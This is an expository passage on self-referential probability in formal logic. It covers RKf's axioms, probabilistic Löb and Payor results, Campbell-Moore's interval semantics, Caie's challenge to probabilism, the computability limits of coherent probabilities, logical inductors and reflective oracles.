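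### Putting the axioms inside the theory

The 2013 approach starts with a probability function and asks what it can believe about itself. We can instead write the laws of probability as axioms for the symbol P and see what follows. This is what Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, did. Their basic system, RKf, adds these principles to a theory of the rational numbers that contains PA:

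- Each sentence has one probability, between 0 and 1.
- An arithmetical sentence without P has probability 1 exactly when it is true.
- P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ), and P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) − P(φ ∧ ψ).
- A disjunction is at least as probable as each of its parts.
- If the system proves φ, then it proves that φ has probability 1.

(Here and in the rest of this discussion of RKf, P is always the symbol, and I leave out the corner brackets.)

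The last principle is a rule like D1 that applies to sentences containing P. Montague's contradiction requires both such a rule and the principle that whatever the agent knows is true. RKf avoids the contradiction because certainty need not imply truth. If a builder reserves probability 1 for necessary truths, a policy philosophers call regularity, then certainty does imply truth and the contradiction returns.

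RKf is consistent, and we can interpret its theorems as true of the ordinary numbers, but several natural additions make it inconsistent. One is the principle that if φ is certain (has probability 1), then it is certain that φ is certain. Cieśliński and colleagues derive the contradiction from a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not certain, but Löb's theorem gives a shorter proof. With the new principle, "has probability 1" meets all three of Löb's conditions. RKf also proves that 0 = S0 has probability 0, so it proves that if 0 = S0 is certain, then 0 = S0. By Löb's theorem, RKf with the new principle would then prove 0 = S0.

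The 2013 function breaks the same principle. It gives G probability 1, but gives the sentence P(⌜G⌝) = 1 probability 0.

An agent that uses RKf also can't assert that everything it can prove has probability 1, even though the rule guarantees this for each sentence the agent proves. If it did, it could conclude that 0 = S0 has no proof, because 0 = S0 has probability 0. It would then have proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

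A third casualty is a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. In its best-known form, your probability for φ today, given that tomorrow's will be a, should be a. The version for a single moment, which van Fraassen called uncontroversial, is

P(φ | P(φ) = a) = a, whenever P(φ) = a has positive probability

Cieśliński and colleagues refute the principle with the sentence G, whose negation is equivalent to P(G) = 1. Suppose that P(G) = 1 has positive probability. The principle then requires G to have probability 1 conditional on P(G) = 1, but this conditional probability is 0 because P(G) = 1 implies ¬G. So P(G) = 1 has probability 0. Since ¬G is equivalent to P(G) = 1, ¬G also has probability 0, and G has probability 1. The system has now proved P(G) = 1, so it also proves that P(G) = 1 has probability 1, which contradicts the earlier result that it has probability 0.

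The version about tomorrow also has a problem. If an agent satisfies both RKf and van Fraassen's principle, and its probabilities will in fact be the same tomorrow, it can't be certain that they will be. This is awkward for an agent that expects to hand over to an identical copy.

RKf remains consistent if we add the converse of the certainty principle, which says that whenever it is certain that φ is certain, φ is certain.

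Adding Gaifman's condition to RKf, over the real numbers, gives a stronger system that is consistent but ω-inconsistent. The proof adapts McGee's argument about truth. Cieśliński and colleagues call ω-inconsistency "almost as bad as full inconsistency" and recommend RKf as the background theory for further work. An important weakness of RKf is that it doesn't require the agent to be even approximately right about its own probabilities. Its consistency proof uses a P whose only values are 0 and 1. RKf also assumes an agent that knows every truth of arithmetic.

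### Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma for probabilities

The post *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, to analyze sentences equivalent to their own high probability. A reflective agent need not be certain of φ when T proves P(⌜φ⌝) > 0.3 → φ, so the most direct version of the theorem is false. For example, T proves this implication for the sentence H above, but some reflective functions give H probability 0. Löb's proof fails here because it needs D3, and the version of D3 for certainty is the principle that RKf can't have.

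A close relative of Löb's theorem, known as Payor's lemma, does carry over. Write Bφ for "φ has probability at least 0.9". The lemma is that if RKf, or a consistent extension with the same rule, proves B(Bφ → φ) → φ, then it proves φ. The proof doesn't use D3:

1. φ → (Bφ → φ), by logic.
2. Bφ → B(Bφ → φ), because by 1 the conditional is at least as probable as φ.
3. Bφ → φ, from 2 and the assumption.
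4. B(Bφ → φ), because the system has proved 3, so 3 has probability 1.
5. φ, from 4 and the assumption.

The difference matters for programs like FairBot that act on probabilities. Let E be "both programs cooperate", and suppose both programs use the same P. If each cooperates when E has probability at least 0.9, then E, like H, is equivalent to the statement that its own probability is high. P could then give E probability 0, and both programs would defect. If each instead cooperates when BE → E has probability at least 0.9, the lemma applies and the theory proves that both cooperate. The proof assumes that the programs share a P that satisfies the axioms exactly, which no pair of real programs does.

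### Ranges instead of single values

Campbell-Moore extends Kripke's theory of truth to probability. Sentences like W get a range of probabilities, and the language keeps its standard model.

The construction uses a set of possible worlds. In each world, the agent divides a total weight of 1 among the worlds it considers possible. Campbell-Moore's example is an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. There is one world for each color. In both the blue world and the red world, the agent gives weight 1/2 to each of those two worlds.

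As in Kripke's construction, no sentence about probability has a value at first. The first stage settles "the ball is blue" in each world. The second settles "the probability that the ball is blue is 1/2", which is true in the blue and red worlds. The third settles the probability of that sentence, and so on until no values change.

Suppose there are three worlds with weight 1/3 each, and a sentence is true in the first, false in the second and unsettled in the third. Its probability is at least 1/3 and at most 2/3. The claim that its probability is at least 0.3 is therefore true, the claim that it is at least 0.7 is false, and the claim that it is at least 0.5 is unsettled. If we start with nothing settled, W stays unsettled in every world, so the range for its probability is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

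All the worlds contain only the ordinary numbers. If the weights are countably additive, the construction also satisfies a version of Gaifman's condition suited to ranges. However, some laws of probability fail. For the liar sentence L, even L ∨ ¬L doesn't get probability 1, because it has no value under Kleene's rules. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) also develops a variant in which the agent has a set of probability functions instead of one. Another variant keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities but produces an endless sequence of interpretations, none of which is clearly correct.

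Campbell-Moore's other proposal concerns introspection, the principle that the agent is certain of its own probabilities. Stated directly, it is inconsistent with the probability axioms. She restates it with a truth predicate:

True(⌜the probability of φ is at least a⌝) → it is certain that the probability of φ is at least a

In her semantics this holds whenever the agent is certain which weights it has. It causes no trouble with W, because for any a above 0 the claim that W has probability at least a is not among the true sentences, so the principle doesn't apply. An agent with this form of introspection knows all its settled probabilities, but it has almost no guidance on W, whose probability is given only as a range from 0 to 1, whereas the 2013 approach gives the exact value 0.3.

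### Whether such sentences refute the probability axioms

Probabilism is the view that a rational agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Michael Caie argued in 2013 that self-referential sentences count against it. Campbell-Moore illustrates the problem with an example adapted from Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her degree of belief that she will be promoted is below 1/2, and Alice can't hide what she believes.

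Suppose Alice always knows her own degrees of belief. If her degree of belief that she will get the promotion is below 1/2, she knows this and so should be certain that she will get it. If it is 1/2 or more, she should be certain that she won't. So she can't both know her degrees of belief exactly and obey the laws of probability. Caie concludes that we may have to give up the laws of probability. But the 2013 theorem shows that an agent can keep them by giving up a tiny amount of self-knowledge, which is surely the smaller sacrifice for a program that computes to finite precision.

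Caie also used the standard arguments for probabilism to argue against it. According to one of them, degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability are needlessly inaccurate. Caie pointed out that Alice's degree of belief helps determine whether she gets the promotion, and proposed judging her beliefs by their accuracy in the situation they would bring about. Let x be her degree of belief that she will be promoted, y her degree of belief that she won't, and inaccuracy the sum of the squared errors.

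- If x is below 1/2, she is promoted, and the inaccuracy is (1 − x)² + y², which is always more than 1/4.
- If x is 1/2 or more, she isn't promoted, and the inaccuracy is x² + (1 − y)². This is smallest at x = 1/2 and y = 1, where it is exactly 1/4.

Alice's best choice is therefore to believe to degree 1/2 that the promotion will happen and to degree 1 that it won't. These degrees add up to 1.5, but the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. If Alice obeys those laws, the best she can do is to believe each to degree 1/2, which gives an inaccuracy of 1/2.

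Campbell-Moore replies that, in other cases, Caie's criterion for judging beliefs requires negative degrees of belief, or different degrees of belief in logically equivalent sentences, and that what it requires depends on how we measure inaccuracy. She takes this as a reason to reject the criterion and keep probabilism. She proposes instead that an agent should judge possible degrees of belief by how accurate it expects them to be, given its current ones.

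The other argument uses bets. According to the standard version, someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker can guarantee Alice a loss whatever her degrees of belief. If x is 1/2 or more, the bookmaker charges her x for a ticket that pays 1 if she is promoted. She isn't promoted, so she loses x. If x is below 1/2, the bookmaker buys the ticket from her for x. She is promoted and has to pay 1, so she loses 1 − x. Under Caie's modified test, the best degrees of belief are therefore those with the smallest guaranteed loss. Campbell-Moore answers that Alice shouldn't bet in line with her degrees of belief in a case like this.

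## Computing the probabilities

The functions in the last section exist, but an agent can use one only if it can find its values. A function P on sentences is computable if a program can approximate the probability of any sentence to any chosen precision. It is limit computable if a program can produce guesses that converge to the probability, though the program need not give a bound on how long they take to get close. It is definable if some formula of arithmetic picks out the approximations, even if no program can find them. Every computable function is limit computable, and every limit computable function is definable. For a consistent theory T whose axioms a program can recognise, coherent probabilities can be limit computable but not computable, so a program that must answer by a deadline has to give up some coherence.

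### When every truth has probability 1

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, add "empirical" predicates, such as H(n) for "toss n lands heads", to the language of arithmetic. All their models have the ordinary numbers and give arithmetic its usual meaning, so only the empirical predicates vary from model to model. A purely arithmetical sentence is therefore true in every model or in none, and its probability is 1 or 0.

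No formula of arithmetic can define such a P. If one did, "the sentence with code x has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

Gaifman and Snir therefore classify P by its values on the simplest empirical sentences, which combine claims like H(5) using "and", "or" and "not". For a fair coin, H(1) ∧ ¬H(2) ∧ H(5) has probability 1/8, and a program can compute all such values, so P counts as computable by this definition. These values determine the rest of P, because Gaifman's condition gives the probability of a general claim as a limit over its instances. Mercier and colleagues object that these simple sentences contain no arithmetic except numerals. "Every prime-numbered toss lands heads" isn't among them, although the point of including arithmetic was to express hypotheses like that.

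Even on the simple sentences, P is harder to define if it rules out fewer hypotheses. If P treats the tosses as those of a fair coin, it gives "every toss lands heads" probability 0, even after a million heads. Gaifman and Snir call this dogmatism, and they prove that P must be more complex to give positive probability to wider classes of hypotheses.

### What Gaifman's condition forces

A builder might hope to escape by allowing nonstandard models. Suppose P only has to be coherent for PA and satisfy Gaifman's condition. Mercier and colleagues prove that P still gives every arithmetical sentence 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. (Their printed theorem has a product where the addition law for probabilities needs a sum.) The proof works upwards from simple sentences:

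1. PA proves or refutes every sentence whose quantifiers all have bounds, so these sentences get the right values.
2. Suppose ∃x F(x) is true and the instances of F already have the right values. Some F(k) has probability 1, and so does every disjunction that includes it. By Gaifman's condition, ∃x F(x) has probability 1.
3. If ∃x F(x) is false, every instance has probability 0. So does every finite disjunction of instances, and the limit is 0.
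4. A negation has 1 minus the probability of the original sentence, so it gets the right value too. Since ∀x means ¬∃x¬, the argument extends to any number of alternating quantifiers.

For example, T proves of each particular number that it doesn't code a proof of 0 = S0. Gaifman's condition then gives probability 1 to the claim that no number codes such a proof, so the agent is certain that T is consistent, even though T can't prove this.

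In the last section, we made a reflective P satisfy Gaifman's condition for ordinary arithmetic by adding every arithmetical truth to T. This theorem shows that any other way of satisfying it would have given the same values. Deleting the condition from the list of requirements doesn't remove it if we still keep only models made of the ordinary numbers, because every object in those models has a numeral, and Mercier and colleagues show that the condition then follows from the other laws.

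### Building a limit computable probability

Without Gaifman's condition, P only has to be coherent, so it gives probability 1 to what T proves but not to every truth. Mercier and colleagues construct such a P from an idea of Feferman's:

1. List all the sentences, and start with the theorems of T.
2. Take each sentence φ in turn. If the theory so far doesn't refute φ, add φ. Otherwise add ¬φ.
3. The result is a consistent theory that settles every sentence. Give its members probability 1 and all other sentences 0.

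This P can't learn, because conditioning never changes a probability of 0 or 1. To fix this, we can build several theories from different starting assumptions and mix them with rational weights that add up to 1. Suppose the first theory starts with H(1) and H(2) and has weight 1/2. The second starts with H(1) and ¬H(2), the third starts with ¬H(1) and H(2), and both have weight 1/4. Then P(H(2)) is 3/4. If the first toss lands heads, that rules out the third theory, and the probability of H(2) falls to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3.

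An agent that mixes only three theories soon stops learning, and adding more theories only delays this. Two tosses leave at most one of the three, and after that no evidence changes the agent's probabilities. If both tosses land tails, the evidence had probability 0, so the agent can't condition on it.

No program can carry out step 2 directly, because it would have to determine that a search for a refutation will never succeed. But a program can make provisional decisions at each stage s by checking only proofs of up to s symbols. If a longer search refutes a sentence it had added, it switches to the negation and redoes the later decisions. A decision can switch back only if an earlier one has changed, so the first ten decisions together change at most 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 times. Every decision eventually stops changing, which makes P limit computable.

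The program has no way to detect when a decision has settled. Suppose an early sentence is "program q never halts", which the program adds immediately. If q halts after a trillion steps, T can prove that it halts, and the program has to reverse its decision and any others that depended on it. Until then, its estimate for the sentence is 1, when the correct value is 0.

Mercier and colleagues compare this with statistics, where many methods are also exact only in the limit. Statisticians trust such methods on finite data because they know roughly how fast the error shrinks. Here there is no such rate, and we can't even tell whether the current guess is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues conclude that the function is useless for their purposes, which is fair if an agent has no other information.

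### Why no program computes a coherent probability

A better construction can't remove the difficulty. If a program could compute a coherent P, a second program could use it to build a complete theory by adding each sentence or its negation in turn, as in the last section's construction but without the randomness. For each sentence, it would approximate the probability of each option together with everything chosen so far, more and more closely, until one probability is definitely above 0, and then choose that option. This search always ends, because the two probabilities add up to the probability of everything chosen so far, which is positive, and the program never has to establish that a probability is exactly 0.

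As before, choosing only options with positive probability keeps the theory consistent. So the program would decide membership in a consistent theory that extends T and settles every sentence. No program can do this, by Rosser's version of Gödel's first theorem.

No program can compute even one-sided estimates that converge to the probability of every sentence. If a program could produce converging lower bounds, its lower bounds for ¬φ would yield upper bounds for φ, and P would be computable. This holds for every coherent P for T, including the reflective functions of the last section.

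Mercier and colleagues end by suggesting probabilities over sets of sentences that need not be consistent. An agent would then have to respect only the logical connections it has noticed. An earlier proposal does something similar.

### Probabilities as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that writes a finite table of probabilities every day and revises it as it learns more logic. For example, T settles whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, so a coherent P must give that claim probability 0 or 1 from the beginning, but the table can give it 0.1 until the program has a reason to change that.

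Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true. On day n, a separate process publishes some theorems, such as all those with a proof of at most n characters. Programs called traders buy and sell shares at the listed prices. Each day, a trader has time polynomial in n to write a rule for how many shares to trade. The rule must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices never causes a sudden jump in the number of shares traded.

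One trader, for example, compares the prices of φ and ¬¬φ. If φ costs 0.40 and ¬¬φ costs 0.50, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of ¬¬φ. It gains one cent, and the two holdings cancel out whether φ is true or false.

We value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of true and false to sentences that respects the connectives and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose T proves φ ∨ ψ but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30, for 5 dollars in total. Once φ ∨ ψ is published, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars under every remaining assignment. A trader who can keep buying at those prices exploits the market, even though neither sentence ever becomes a theorem.

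A logical inductor is a computable sequence of price tables that no such trader exploits. To construct one, Garrabrant and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. **Answer one trader.** Because the trader's rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which it has nothing to gain. The program searches through fractions for prices that limit the trader's possible gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Its gains over all days then add up to at most 1 dollar.
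2. **Combine the traders.** On day n, the program merges the first n traders on a list of all efficient ones. It gives later traders smaller weights and caps the losses of each, so that a bad trader's losses can't hide a good trader's profits.
3. **Set the prices.** The program applies step 1 to the combined trader. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, and step 1 prevents that.

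The prices must converge. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.5, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The limiting prices are also coherent. For example, if a published theorem's price stayed at 0.9, a trader could buy a share every day and gain ten cents on each one.

So the limit is another coherent, limit computable P, but the criterion also makes the prices useful before they converge. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even when its shortest proof is too long to have been found by then. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits of π, the price on day n of "the nth digit of π is 7" tends to 0.1.

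Let T be PA and take any computable function f, however fast it grows. The day-n price of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" tends to 1. The price of "PA is consistent" tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes it. The limit therefore violates Gaifman's condition, as any definable, coherent P must.

### "My price today is below 0.3"

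The 2013 approach needed a new symbol for the agent's probabilities, but a program computes a logical inductor's prices, so ordinary arithmetic can describe them. For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Wₙ that T proves equivalent to "the price of Wₙ on day n is below 0.3". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of Wₙ tends to 0.3 as n grows. We can see why by considering two traders.

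- Suppose the price is below 0.28 on infinitely many days. On those days Wₙ is true, so a trader can buy a share for less than 0.28 and later receive 1 dollar. It waits for each share to pay before buying another, so it never has more than 28 cents at risk, but its profits grow without limit.
- Suppose the price is above 0.32 on infinitely many days. On those days Wₙ is false, so a trader can sell a share for more than 0.32 and never have to pay out. It also waits for each sentence to be settled before it sells again.

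To keep the rules continuous, the first trader gradually reduces its order to zero as the price rises from 0.28 to 0.29, and the second does the same as the price falls from 0.32 to 0.31. The argument works for any margin around 0.3, so the price converges to 0.3.

A trader that bought at every price below 0.3 and sold at every other price would profit whatever the program did. The continuity requirement excludes this trader, just as the 2013 principle avoids a contradiction by leaving a margin.

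Each Wₙ is also a claim about a computation, so anyone can check it by rerunning the program. If the day-n price is 0.29998, for example, Wₙ is true. An efficient trader can't reliably predict which side of 0.3 the price will fall on. The proportion of true sentences among W₁ to Wₙ keeps returning close to 0.3 as n grows.

### What a logical inductor knows about itself

A logical inductor also learns what probabilities it assigns. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be sentences that a program can write quickly. If the day-n probability of φₙ is always between 0.41 and 0.59, the day-n probability of "the probability of φₙ today is between 0.4 and 0.6" tends to 1. If the day-n probability of φₙ is always below 0.39 or above 0.61, the probability of that claim tends to 0. The margin of 0.01 can shrink to zero as n grows. These results describe the sequence in the long run and don't guarantee anything about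 a particular sentence on a particular day.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove two results about trust in future prices. First, today's price of φₙ is approximately the inductor's current expectation of its price on a later day. If a rise were predictable, a trader would profit by buying now. Second, conditional on the later price being above 0.8, today's probability for φₙ is at least about 0.8. This is close to van Fraassen's principle, which led to contradictions for exact values. Their version replaces the sharp condition "above 0.8" with one that takes effect gradually just above 0.8.

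Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of self-trust, because the inductor never proves that its conclusions are true. The self-trust applies only to later prices from the same program, so an agent can't use it directly to approve a successor with a different design.

### Why the algorithm is impractical

The search in step 1 tries combinations of fractions for many sentences at once, which takes far too long for any real use. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, and note that it has no method for choosing what to reason about.

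A faster computer wouldn't supply the missing finite-time guarantees. If a program could compute, for every sentence, a day by which its price would be within a given distance of the limit, the limiting P would be computable, and we have just seen that it can't be. A more basic problem is that a logical inductor remains one however its prices are changed on finitely many days. The first billion tables could be nonsense and the sequence would still meet the criterion, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the table an agent is using now is any good.

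A builder can still use a few simple traders to test an agent's probabilities, such as the one that compares φ with ¬¬φ and the one that buys low and sells high. If a trader's profits keep growing while its possible losses stay small, the agent's probabilities are missing a pattern. A lack of profit over a finite period doesn't prove that they aren't missing one.

### Asking about programs instead of sentences

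A reasoner that only needs to predict other programs can use codes for programs and leave sentences aside. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, study programs that can flip coins and consult an oracle, a device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. A question consists of the code of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle, even about itself. For programs that always halt with output 0 or 1, a reflective oracle must answer

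- yes, if the probability is greater than p
- no, if the probability is less than p
- either yes or no, possibly at random, if the probability is exactly p

Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If its probability of outputting 1 were above 0.3, the oracle would always answer yes and M would always output 0. If it were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer no and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly 0.3, and the oracle must answer yes 70% of the time. With a threshold of 1/2, the program is a version of the liar paradox. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which uses reflective oracles in a theory of learning among several agents, notes that every valid oracle must then answer yes exactly half the time.

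Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all such programs at once. An agent can then find M's output probability by repeatedly halving an interval, asking the oracle about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Random answers do not cause errors, because the oracle randomises only when the threshold equals that probability.

An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions in a world that contains other agents, by asking which action has the higher expected payoff. Fallenstein and colleagues show that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none could do better by changing only its own action. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, each agent plays heads half the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect because each takes the other's action as given, whereas the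 two FairBots cooperated because each acted on a proof about the other.

No program can replace the oracle, or even estimate to within 1/3 how often it answers yes. If one could, we could write a program M that uses it to estimate how often the oracle answers yes when asked whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. M would then output 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, which contradicts the estimate.

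- If the estimate is above 1/2, M outputs 0, so the oracle must never answer yes. But the true frequency is above 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.
- If the estimate is at most 1/2, M outputs 1, so the oracle must always answer yes. But the true frequency is at most 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that a limit computable reflective oracle exists, which is the same level of computability that Mercier and colleagues reached for coherent probabilities.

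Reflective oracles also can't decide whether programs halt. If M might run forever, the later definitions let the oracle divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never halts. The oracle can then assign 1 any probability from 0.5 to 0.8. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes a more general kind of oracle, whose answers can be random for any threshold in that range. Halving the interval may then give different values on different runs, and the probability is their average.

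This seriously limits reasoning about sentences. To ask about ∃x F(x), an agent could write a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, and outputs 1 if it finds a number that satisfies F. If no number does, the program never halts and the oracle can give any answer. Logical inductors instead assign a probability to every sentence, including those that no computation settles.

### A predictor among its own hypotheses

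The oracle is more useful for predicting a sequence of observations. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction mixes all the hypotheses in a large class, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Its predictions are only limit computable. Enlarging the class to include hypotheses that depend on these predictions makes the new mixture even harder to compute. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, avoids this regress by using a predictor that belongs to its own class, since both the predictor and the hypotheses it mixes are programs with access to a reflective oracle.

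Suppose that in a sequence of bits every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn even this, if someone chooses the odd bits by looking at its predictions. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns it:

1. Construct a second predictor that follows the rule on even bits and copies the first predictor's forecasts on odd bits.
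2. The second predictor belongs to the class, because programs in the class can compute the first predictor's forecasts.
3. The first predictor's total loss can exceed that of any member of the class by at most a fixed amount. (The loss on each bit is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the bit that occurs.)
4. The two have the same loss on odd bits, so the first predictor's total loss on even bits is finite. Its probability for the correct even bit must therefore tend to 1.

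Kusum also bounds the expected number of large mistakes. If the rule's description and a fixed constant total 100 bits, the expected number of times the predictor is off from the right probability by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. We can't tell from the bound when those mistakes will occur, and the constant depends on the predictor and the coding.

The reflective predictor also has a stronger calibration guarantee than a logical inductor. If it keeps making forecasts that give the next bit a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 of being 1, the proportion of 1s on those occasions, with forecasts near the ends of the range counting for less, eventually stays within or arbitrarily close to that range. For logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues prove in general only that the average error keeps returning close to zero, and they need timely feedback to prove that it converges. Kusum's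 predictor always has such feedback because it sees each bit before it predicts the next, whereas an agent that reasons about mathematics may wait indefinitely to learn whether a sentence is true.
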